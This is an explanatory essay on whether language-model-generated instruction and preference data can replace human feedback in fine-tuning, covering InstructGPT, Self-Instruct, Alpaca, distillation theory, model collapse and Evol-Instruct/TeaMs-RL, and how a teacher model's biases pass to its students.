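# Can instruction data written by language models replace human feedback in alignment, and what values does such data pass on?

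## How models are fine-tuned, and where generated data comes in

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, much of it from the web. They then train it again, on far less data, so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing text. Developers also use this later training, called fine-tuning, to try to make the model helpful, truthful and harmless, an aim the field calls alignment. For early models, people supplied nearly all the fine-tuning data. They wrote requests, answered them, and judged which of several model answers was better. From late 2022 on, developers increasingly used language models to generate this data. Typically, a stronger model, the teacher, writes answers to a large set of requests, and developers train another model, the student, on those answers. Some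 developers then skip having people judge the student's answers. How much they lose by skipping this step depends on what each step of fine-tuning contributes.

### From predicting text to answering requests

The first round of training, pretraining, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, give the loss (the quantity that training makes small) as

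$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss falls when the model gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. Nothing in it rewards a useful answer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example of the consequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead returned three more story assignments, none of which mentioned a frog. This is a sensible guess at how a web page would continue, since a page with one writing exercise often has others.

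OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a family of fine-tuned GPT-3 models. The models are long out of date, but their two-stage training pipeline became the pattern for later models. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers, and the second is training on preferences between answers.

For the first stage OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, and had them write model answers. The training set held 12,725 requests (OpenAI calls them prompts). The contractors had written 11,295 of these themselves, a count that includes the same instruction paired with different worked examples, and OpenAI's customers had sent in the rest. Given a request $x$ and a written answer $y$, supervised fine-tuning uses the pretraining loss again and usually counts only the tokens of the answer:

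$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model viewed as a policy, a rule that gives each request a probability distribution over answers. The formula does not depend on who wrote $y$, so a developer can replace the contractors' answers with a teacher model's without changing the training code.

The second stage starts from comparisons. For each of 33,207 requests a contractor ranked between four and nine model answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a single request yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To turn these into something a computer can maximise, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that reads a request and an answer and puts out one number, $r(x,y)$. The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from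 1952 for the outcome of paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between two rewards matters. People choose each answer half the time when the gap is 0, and choose the one with the higher reward about 73% of the time when the gap is 1. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other.

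The last step needs no further human labels. The model answers 31,144 customer requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifts the model towards answers that score well. Without the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to protect performance on standard benchmarks, the objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

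The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model that came out of the first stage. The coefficient $\beta$ (0.02 for InstructGPT) sets the strength of the penalty. Ji and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few answers that happen to score high. They also describe a later shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. DPO replaces $r$ in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the first-stage model, and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It still needs a person or a model to judge which answer in each pair is better.

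In Ouyang and colleagues' own test of what the second stage added, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone in 73.4% of comparisons. Better instruction data would have had to close roughly this gap to replace human feedback in 2022. The gap may understate the role of human feedback, because OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the supervised model to keep, so the baseline also benefited from people's rankings.

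Reinforcement learning also took more computation than supervised fine-tuning, 60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9, though both are small beside the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Collecting human comparisons takes further money and time. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on this kind of training, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about 500,000 dollars, with deliveries spread over six weeks, and warns that teams often throw out much of the early batches. A developer with a small budget therefore has good reason to want to stop after stage one.

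### Four places where people come in

Human judgement enters this pipeline through the requests, the answers, the preferences, and the written guidelines that tell labellers what to prefer. A developer can replace each of these separately, and a claim that a model was trained "without human data" usually covers only one or two of the four.

The requests in the fine-tuning data determine what the model practises. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's customer requests, while the public datasets of the time leaned towards classification and short factual questions. GPT-3 models that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned on two of those public collections performed worse than their own supervised model. A language model can also generate requests by reading a handful of examples and writing new ones. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch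 with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the model first proposes topics and then writes requests for each, which is meant to cover more adversarial requests. TeaMs-RL uses reinforcement learning to improve the instructions themselves.

A teacher model most often takes over writing the answers, but a model can instead write requests to fit answers that people wrote. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used human-written web documents as the answers and had a model write a request that each document would answer well. The model then selected the best pairs in a second pass. The requests in such data are synthetic, but most of the wording that the student imitates is still human.

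In AI feedback, a language model replaces the person who reads two answers and picks one. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs 1 to 10 dollars or more, and an AI judgement less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about the two, that human labels are noisy but have little systematic error, while AI labels are consistent but have errors that recur throughout the data. If this is right, collecting more AI labels won't average those errors out.

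The guidelines are easy to overlook because they never appear in the training data. OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions that defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" for the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Models can only partly replace people at this stage. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles, but people still choose the principles.

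### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

The best-known method for generating requests and answers together is Self-Instruct. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested it on the plain pretrained GPT-3, which both generated the training data and was fine-tuned on it.

1. People write 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. These start the task pool.
2. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier, and shows them to the model, which continues the list with new instructions.
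3. The model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task. If it is not, the model writes an input and then the output. If it is, the model first lists the possible labels and then writes an input for each. The researchers added this detour because the model otherwise favoured one label; asked for examples of grammatical errors to detect, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
4. Filters discard an instruction whose overlap with any existing one reaches 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. They also remove duplicates, malformed examples, and tasks that mention things like images.
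5. The surviving instructions join the pool, and the loop repeats. At the end the researchers fine-tune the original model on everything collected.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One author checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were correct. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark from 6.8 to 39.9 (ROUGE-L again, on a scale to 100), against 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model. This may be partly because the untuned GPT-3 often failed at the form of the task, rambling and running on past the answer, and an answer with a wrong fact in it can still teach the form.

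Wang and colleagues chose the early InstructGPT version because it, too, came from supervised fine-tuning, on human demonstrations. The comparison is therefore between generated and human answers within stage one. It does not test stage two, so the near-tie is not evidence that generated data can replace human feedback. When the people who had written another 252 everyday instructions rated the models' answers, the later InstructGPT versions did better than both. Wang and colleagues also suggested using human annotators or a reward model to improve their data.

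Another experiment in the same paper used a form of distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's output. The researchers kept their generated requests, had the strongest InstructGPT version rewrite all the answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. Human ratings rose by 10%. By contrast, adding more of the original data made almost no difference beyond 16,000 instructions.

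Alpaca, released by a Stanford group in March 2023, was a cheap version of Self-Instruct and the first to be widely copied. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from the same 175 seed tasks, simplified the loop, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (the strongest InstructGPT version) write 52,000 instructions with answers for less than 500 dollars. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost less than 100 dollars, and there was no second stage. Five of the student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 blind. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

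That result made the two-stage pipeline look unnecessary, but it came from five judges, all of them authors, who assessed single exchanges on ordinary requests such as emails and social media posts. The release also lists problems that the score did not measure. Alpaca made up facts more readily than its teacher, text-davinci-003 (it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital), it produced toxic text and stereotypes, and the group stated that it had not designed adequate safety measures. Alpaca's answers were short because text-davinci-003's were short, an early and harmless example of a student model picking up a trait from its teacher.

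Alpaca also differs from Self-Instruct in how the model that wrote its data had been trained. GPT-3 had not been trained on human feedback when it wrote its own training data. Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, came from a line of models that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues note that the newer engines in the line used more data, or algorithms such as PPO. Alpaca skipped the human feedback stage, but its teacher may well have gone through one, in which case the contractors' preferences reached Alpaca through the teacher's answers. An experiment that drops human feedback for the student but uses a teacher trained on it shows that the feedback need not be collected twice. It is harder to test whether the feedback could have been left out altogether.

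Generated instruction datasets have since grown much larger. Lambert estimates that Alpaca's had about 10 million tokens, while Tülu 3, an open dataset from 2024, had about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had about 10 billion. He judges that synthetic data has "largely won" for instruction data. For preference data, he considers the evidence mixed. Academic studies find that AI feedback performs comparably to human feedback, but the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert says it is unknown how much the training of the newest models relies on each.

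### Three things "aligned" can mean

A student model can be as aligned as its teacher in one sense of the word but less aligned in another, and much of the disagreement over generated data comes from confusing these senses.

The most common one is following instructions, which means the model does what the user asked. Researchers measure it by how often judges prefer one model's answers to another's, by quality ratings, and by scores on benchmark tasks. Nearly all the results for Self-Instruct and Alpaca above are of this kind, and so is InstructGPT's main result, that labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

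Testing whether a model avoids harm requires other measures, such as counts of toxic continuations, tests for invented facts, rates of compliance with dangerous requests, and paired sentences that differ only in, say, a person's gender, which an unbiased model would consider equally probable. InstructGPT improved less consistently on these measures. Ouyang and colleagues found that it made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and more when told to be toxic. It showed no improvement on the paired sentences. The least toxic of their models was the one with supervised fine-tuning alone, but labellers also liked its continuations least in that test, perhaps because they were very short or degenerate. Better instruction-following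 can therefore make a model more dangerous when users ask for harmful output, and a model can score low on toxicity because it writes very little.

The remaining sense concerns whose values the model reflects. The natural way to measure this is to ask a model and people from different countries or groups the same survey questions, then compare the spread of answers. Ouyang and colleagues ran no such comparison. They wrote that they had aligned the model to their labellers, to themselves because they wrote the guidelines, and to customers from a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees. Of the 19 labellers who answered a questionnaire, most came from the United States or South and Southeast Asia, and about three quarters were under 35. Their closest check used a second set of labellers who had produced no training data. These labellers also preferred InstructGPT, but they came from the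 same vendors as the first set.

The mathematics of the second stage is one reason to keep this sense separate from the other two. The labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller, so the data rarely record disagreement. Suppose 73 people in 100 prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model represents this split as a reward gap of about 1. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.02$ a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{50}$. Real training stops far short of that optimum, but it still pushes the policy towards giving the majority's answer nearly every time, even when 27 people in 100 would have chosen the other.

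## What theory predicts about learning from another model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes a student imitate whatever answers its data contains, so the simplest theory starts from a student that imitates them perfectly. Suppose that for a request $x$ the answers in the data follow a distribution $q(y \mid x)$. Lambert splits the average loss of a student $p$ into two terms:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

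The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and reaches its minimum of zero only when they are equal. With enough data and a large enough network, the student therefore ends up matching $q$.

If a teacher model wrote a share $g$ of the answers and people wrote the rest, $q$ is a mixture, and so is the ideal student:

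$$p = (1-g)\,p_{\text{human}} + g\,p_{\text{teacher}}.$$

In a simple example, a request has two possible answers, A and B. People give A 50% of the time, and the teacher gives it 80% of the time. If half the data is generated by the teacher, a student that imitates the data perfectly gives A 65% of the time. It differs from people by 15 points, which is the generated share of the data, $g$, times the teacher's difference of 30 points. With $g = 1$, as for Alpaca, the student differs by the full 30 points. The student never gives A more often than the teacher does, so perfect imitation passes on a bias without amplifying it.

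The formula and $g$ both apply to each request separately. A dataset can be half human-written overall and still contain only generated answers to questions about religion. On those questions $g$ is 1, and the human answers about cooking or Python do not reduce the teacher's bias.

### How a bias can grow

A bias can grow during sampling. Developers usually set a temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 0.5$ the student's 65% becomes about 78%, and if it always gives its most probable answer, 65% becomes 100%. The same thing can happen earlier, when the teacher writes the data. In the sequence-level distillation that Lambert describes, the teacher supplies one high-probability answer per request, and the student is trained as if that answer were the teacher's whole distribution. A student of the 80% teacher would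 then be trained only on answer A, although the teacher would have given B one time in five.

The training objective can have a similar effect. In on-policy distillation, which Lambert says developers used for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. This reverses the divergence to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. The direction matters only if the student is too small to match its teacher exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises such a student heavily for ruling out anything the teacher might write, so it spreads its probability widely. The reversed objective penalises it only for writing things the teacher finds improbable, so it concentrates on the teacher's most common answers. Developers accept this because a student trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Lambert draws an analogy to an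 imitation-learning analysis in which the accumulated error can grow with the square of the answer's length, and training on the student's own answers makes that growth linear.

Selection also shifts the distribution. Suppose the student that gives answer A 65% of the time writes two answers to each request, and a judge picks one to keep. If the judge gives A a reward one point higher than B, then under the Bradley-Terry model it picks A in 73% of the pairs that contain both answers, and A makes up 76% of the kept data. If a new model is trained on that data and its answers are selected in the same way, A's share rises to 84%, and another round raises it to 90%. The share keeps rising because each round applies the same mild preference to data that earlier rounds have already shifted.

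### Noise and bias in judgements

A mistaken judgement does lasting harm only if other judgements repeat the mistake. Suppose annotators choose the better of two answers 70% of the time and err independently. A majority of 11 is then right about 92% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. An AI judge that always prefers the longer answer mislabels every pair in which the longer answer is worse, and asking it 11 times gives the same wrong label each time.

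*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual model of human error, $R_{\text{human}}(x) = R^*(x) + \epsilon$, in which $R^*$ is the true reward and $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging $n$ such labels leaves an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. If the labels also share a systematic error $b$, the expected squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$, which never falls below $b^2$. For example, if a human label has $\sigma = 1$ and no bias, and an AI label has $\sigma = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, a single AI label has an expected squared error of 0.10, the same as the average of ten human labels. Averaging more AI labels can't bring the error below 0.09, while averaging twelve human labels brings it to about 0.083. On these numbers, AI feedback is the better choice for a small project, but not for a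 developer that can afford many careful human labels.

This is the reasoning behind the rule of thumb in Lambert's book that human preferences are "high-noise, low-bias" and synthetic ones are "low-noise, high-bias". The numbers above only illustrate it. According to *Synthetic Data*, the publisher Manning's summary of the chapter, it is common to send most comparisons to a model, but hard or high-stakes ones to people. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) adds that when the judge's principles are flawed, consistency makes matters worse because training then instils the flaws efficiently.

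The rule's weak point is the "low-bias" condition, because people share misconceptions and voting doesn't remove those either. Suppose annotators are still right 70% of the time on average, but 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% on the remaining fifth, where a misconception is common. A majority vote of 11 is then right about 81% of the time overall, compared with 92% if errors were independent. On the questions with the misconception, voting lowers accuracy from 30% to 8%.

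*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives reasons to expect such shared errors. People asked about an abstract principle may produce an answer on the spot without holding a settled view (survey researchers call this a non-attitude), and the answer can depend on the wording. "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" are logically equivalent, the paper argues, yet may draw different levels of agreement. If all annotators read the same wording, it shifts their answers in the same direction. Human and AI feedback are therefore usually both biased, and the choice between them depends on how large each bias is on the questions at hand and whether anyone can measure it.

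A small set of human labels can help correct an AI judge's estimate of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that people prefer one answer with a model's estimate of it. The survey also cites work from 2026 that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and proves that human preferences can be recovered under certain conditions. The simplest version of the idea uses the human labels to estimate the judge's error, then subtracts it. Suppose an AI judge prefers the formal answer in 80% of 100,000 pairs. People label 1,000 of the same pairs, and on those the judge's figure is 12 percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate for the whole set is 68%. This correction needs far fewer human labels than labelling every pair would.

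### When a student keeps its teacher's error

Yamamoto and Wainwright build a training method on a similar correction. In Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, there is a set of source examples with known correct outputs and a set of target inputs without any. In the standard method, soft matching, the teacher learns from the source examples and predicts outputs for the target inputs, and the student fits those predictions. In the proposed method, the teacher learns to predict the student's errors:

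1. The student makes predictions on the source examples, and the program computes each error (the residual), which for squared loss is the prediction minus the correct output.
2. The teacher fits these residuals and estimates what the student's errors are on the target inputs.
3. The student moves its predictions against the estimated errors, within the limits of what it can represent, and the loop repeats.

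The residual method helps even when the teacher has a consistent defect. Suppose the teacher shrinks everything it learns to 80% of its true size, and the correct output is 10. With soft matching, the student learns 8, no matter how many examples it sees. With the residual method, a student that starts at 0 has an error of −10. The teacher estimates the error as −8, so the student moves to 8. The error is now −2, which the teacher estimates as −1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, and then to 9.92. The defect makes each correction too small, but the student keeps moving toward 10 as long as any error remains.

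The formal result concerns kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves and shrinks them by an amount $\lambda$, here the source of the teacher's bias. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $R$ a bound on its size, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the source outputs and $n$ the number of source examples. Yamamoto and Wainwright construct problems in which, once $n$ is large enough, the worst-case squared errors satisfy

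$$\text{soft matching: } \ge c_1 R^2, \qquad \text{residual method: } \le c_0 R^2 s^{2\beta/(2\alpha+1)}.$$

Here $s = \sigma^2/(nR^2)$, which shrinks as the source data grows. The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ do not depend on $n$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly fine detail fades in the source and target inputs. The bound for soft matching holds however one tunes the student. For the residual method with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a thousand times more source data shrinks the bound a hundredfold, and no method using the same data can improve faster. In simulations with other kernels and with small neural networks, soft matching again stopped improving, while the residual method reached a lower error.

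The theorem shows that a biased teacher leaves a permanent error in some regression problems, not that every biased teacher does. A language model that writes answers to requests also can't easily be refitted to a student's residuals. Still, soft matching is close to what developers do when they fine-tune on a teacher's answers, and both have the same flaw. The loss compares the student only with the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't penalize copying the teacher's errors. The remedy needs source examples with correct outputs, and where the question is what people value, those outputs have to come from people.

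### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Text written by models now ends up in the training data of later models, so the student in one round can be the teacher in the next. Lambert cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) on a risk of this, known as model collapse. When each model trains on the previous model's output, the range of outputs narrows, starting with the rare ones, and small mistakes compound.

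When each model learns only from a finite sample of its predecessor's answers, sampling alone can make answers disappear. If a model gives some answer once in 1,000 times and writes 1,000 answers for its successor, that answer has a 37% chance of not appearing. A successor that fits the data perfectly then gives it probability zero, and no later model can recover it. Common answers can disappear too. If the first model gives answer A 80% of the time, the average over many runs stays at 80%, but the rate in each run drifts over the generations. Eventually the model always gives A in about 80% of runs and never gives it in the rest.

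Mixing fresh human answers into each round stops the drift. The mixture formula becomes $p_{t+1} = (1-g)\,p_{\text{human}} + g\,p_t$, and the distance from people shrinks by the factor $g$ every round. With $g = 0.5$, the 80% model is followed by models at 65%, 57.5% and 53.75%. The distance keeps shrinking because each model teaches the next. If the same 80% teacher supplied half the data every time, the students would stay at 65%. The proofs are harder for neural networks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) extends an earlier stability proof that allowed at most one third of the data to be synthetic. It shows that training can be stable with any share of synthetic data, provided that the best model the network can represent is close enough to the real data and training starts near that model.

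Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He says it mostly affects models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, and that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. He cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Feng and colleagues (2024) as evidence that synthetic data works at scale without catastrophic decline. That seems right for capabilities, because a filter can run a program's tests or check a proof, and what passes is correct whoever wrote it. But no such test exists for whether an answer about abortion or euthanasia is good, so a filter for such answers can only apply the preferences of a person or a model.

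Ferbach and colleagues analyse this kind of filtering. In each round the model generates $K$ candidates, a curator with reward function $r$ picks one by the Bradley-Terry rule extended to $K$ options, and the next model trains on the picks. When $K$ is large, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

After $t$ rounds this gives $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to a constant. The policy that maximises the penalised reward in the two-stage pipeline has the same formula, with $\beta = 1/t$. Fifty rounds of picking favourites would therefore match the exact optimum at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that average reward keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward, so the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward.

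They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up generating almost only aeroplanes. In another run the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it had assigned, which was not designed to favour any class. The class proportions still grew increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A developer who filters instruction data for "quality" could introduce a slant in the same way without intending to.

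When real images made up two thirds of the data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward rose before levelling off. Real data therefore limits the effect of selection but does not cancel it. In the two-answer example above, selection raised the share of A from 65% to 90% in three rounds. Replacing half the data with human answers in each round makes that share settle at about 61%, still above the 50% in the human answers.

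The curator's own taste may also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. With curated synthetic data alone, almost any output that starts with a large enough lead can become the only one left, and users end up preferring it. With enough reference data in every round, the system has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. This may require a lot of reference data. They prove a bound on how much one retraining step can magnify a difference, but by itself it guarantees stability only if curated data makes up less than a sixth of the mix. This is a sufficient condition, so larger shares may well be stable too. Real data protects less well against sabotage. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with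 Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), where an attacker chose which images to keep, adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage.

### How a student can end up better than its teacher

A student can do more than dilute its teacher's errors. Yamamoto and Wainwright point out that researchers have known since the 1990s that a student trained on a teacher's outputs can beat one trained on the original data, because the teacher averages out noise in the labels. A student can also average out the teacher's own noise. Suppose a teacher answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time and scatters its mistakes over many wrong answers. An ideal student learns the same probabilities, so it is also right 70% of the time if it samples its answers, but it is right every time if it always gives its most probable answer.

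Sharpened sampling, which caused the harm in the earlier example, is beneficial here. It turns the most common answer into the only answer, which helps where the teacher is usually right and hurts where it is usually wrong. Arithmetic and formatting errors tend to differ from one answer to the next, while a social stereotype recurs in the same direction. A student may well make fewer arithmetic mistakes than its teacher but repeat the teacher's prejudices more consistently.

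A different argument holds that a model can judge conduct better than its default answers suggest. This would explain how a model can improve by training on its own judgments of its answers, even though the only outside information it receives is the principles in the prompt. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that pretraining stores human values as directions in the network's internal representation, and that ordinary text generation makes little use of them.

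In Young's model, a vector $h(x,y)$ represents a request and an answer. The answer's true safety is the inner product $\langle h, v^* \rangle$ plus noise, so answers get safer in the direction $v^*$. The pretrained model favours answers that score high along another direction, $w$. A prompt with written principles makes the model judge answers along a third direction, $v_c$. Training on those judgements shifts the direction the model favours from $w$ to $w + \lambda v_c$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the shift. If $\lambda$ is small and the representations vary equally in all directions, training improves safety exactly when $\langle v_c, v^* \rangle > 0$. Young expects $v_c$ to lie closer to $v^*$ than $w$ does, because most pretraining text has nothing to do with values, while the principles are directly about them.

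Young works through an example in two dimensions:

| | Direction | Inner product with $v^* = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Default generation, $w$ | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 |
| Judgement by the principles, $v_c$ | (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 |
| After training with $\lambda = 1$, rescaled to length 1 | (0.63, 0.78) | 0.63 |

The improvement is large, but training also adds the sideways part of the judge's direction, which is 0.31 and unrelated to safety. As $\lambda$ grows, the model approaches $v_c$, including its error, rather than $v^*$. Principles that activate a bad direction make the model worse than it was before training. For example, if $(-0.8, 0.6)$ replaces $v_c$, the inner product after training is −0.40. Young suggests that innocent-sounding instructions to be authentic or "not preachy" might have this effect.

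The representation also limits how well an AI judge can choose between answers. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the representation captures. In a choice between two answers, a judge that reads the representation perfectly gets only a fraction $\rho$ of the gain available to someone who knows their true safety. More AI judgements don't raise $\rho$, though a larger model might. Young concludes that human feedback remains necessary for values that pretraining text hardly covers, such as norms specific to one culture, new ethical dilemmas and changes in values after the text was collected. The account also fails for qualities like assertiveness, which can be too low or too high, so that no single direction is always better.

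Young offers no new experiments and assumes one true direction $v^*$, even though people disagree about values. "Improvement" here means getting closer to the values in internet text, whatever their slant. Still, the argument weakens the case that a teacher's faults will pass unchanged to a student. If a teacher checks its answers against written principles and revises them before they enter the dataset, those answers may show better conduct than its default ones.

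### Human feedback inside the teacher

A teacher that has been through the two-stage pipeline adds another source of values to the data. The substitution behind DPO implies that an ideally trained teacher's probabilities, relative to those of its first-stage model, contain the reward learned from people's comparisons. A student that learns the teacher's probabilities perfectly therefore behaves as if it had been through the same preference training, even though its developer paid for no comparisons.

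Even if the teacher also had no preference training, some human influence would remain. People wrote most of the pretraining text, and Young's whole argument depends on the values in it. People also write the principles for AI feedback, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes as designers extending their own judgement through the system. Lambert writes that, in practice, human data seeds the initial progress and synthetic data scales it up.

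Some of the human feedback given to the teacher doesn't reach the student. Preference training pushes the teacher towards the majority's choice, so the student can learn from its answers what most people preferred, but not how large the majority was. The teacher's answers also contain no feedback on the student's own mistakes. In the two-stage pipeline, people compare answers written by models from the same line as the one in training, so they can correct its typical errors. A smaller student makes errors that its teacher doesn't, such as Alpaca's false claim about Tanzania's capital, and human feedback on the teacher would rarely have corrected these.

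## Experiments that leave out the human feedback stage

If a teacher model's answers carry what it learned from human feedback, a developer might get a well-behaved model from supervised fine-tuning alone. In *TeaMs-RL*, Gu, Knoll and Jin (2024) claim to have trained such a model. They used reinforcement learning to improve the requests in the instruction data. They wrote that this data "alone suffices for fine-tuning" and that developers can therefore skip the human feedback stage. They tested the model mainly on knowledge and common sense, and did not test it for harm or bias.

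### Evol-Instruct and TeaMs-RL

TeaMs-RL builds on Evol-Instruct, a method from *WizardLM* (2023) for making generated requests harder. The WizardLM researchers started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds of the following loop:

1. For each instruction, the program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five of them tell ChatGPT to make the instruction a bit harder: add a constraint, deepen the question, replace general concepts with specific ones, require more steps of reasoning, or add input such as a table or code. The sixth tells it to write a new, rarer instruction from the same domain.
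2. ChatGPT rewrites the instruction and then answers the new version.
3. A filter discards failed rewrites. A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges it equal to the original, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, if the answer contains only punctuation and filler words, or if the answer is shorter than 80 words and contains "sorry". The old instruction then goes back into the pool for another try.

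The WizardLM researchers made 624,000 calls to ChatGPT to produce 250,000 instructions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a sample of 70,000, to match the size of a rival dataset. Ten annotators then compared the resulting model, WizardLM, with ChatGPT on 218 test instructions. WizardLM won 28.0% of the comparisons and ChatGPT 40.8%, but on the hardest instructions WizardLM led 42.9% to 35.0%. When GPT-4 judged the answers, ChatGPT won on the hardest instructions too.

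The rule about "sorry" removes some of the examples from which a student model could learn to refuse harmful requests. The researchers took a short apology to mean that ChatGPT found the instruction too difficult, but ChatGPT also apologised briefly when it refused a harmful request.

TeaMs-RL replaces the random choice of rewriting prompt with a learned one. Gu and colleagues train an instructor, which combines a policy network with the open model WizardLM-13b, starting from a single instruction such as "How to cook food". At each step the instructor chooses one of the six rewriting operations. A reviewer model, again WizardLM-13b, compares the instructions before and after and answers "Equal" or "Not Equal", using nearly the same prompt as WizardLM's filter. The reward is 0 for "Equal" and 1 for "Not Equal". The policy $\pi$ learns to maximise

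$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi,\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the current instruction, $a_t$ is the chosen operation, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Training took 896 queries to WizardLM-13b and less than an hour on two graphics processors.

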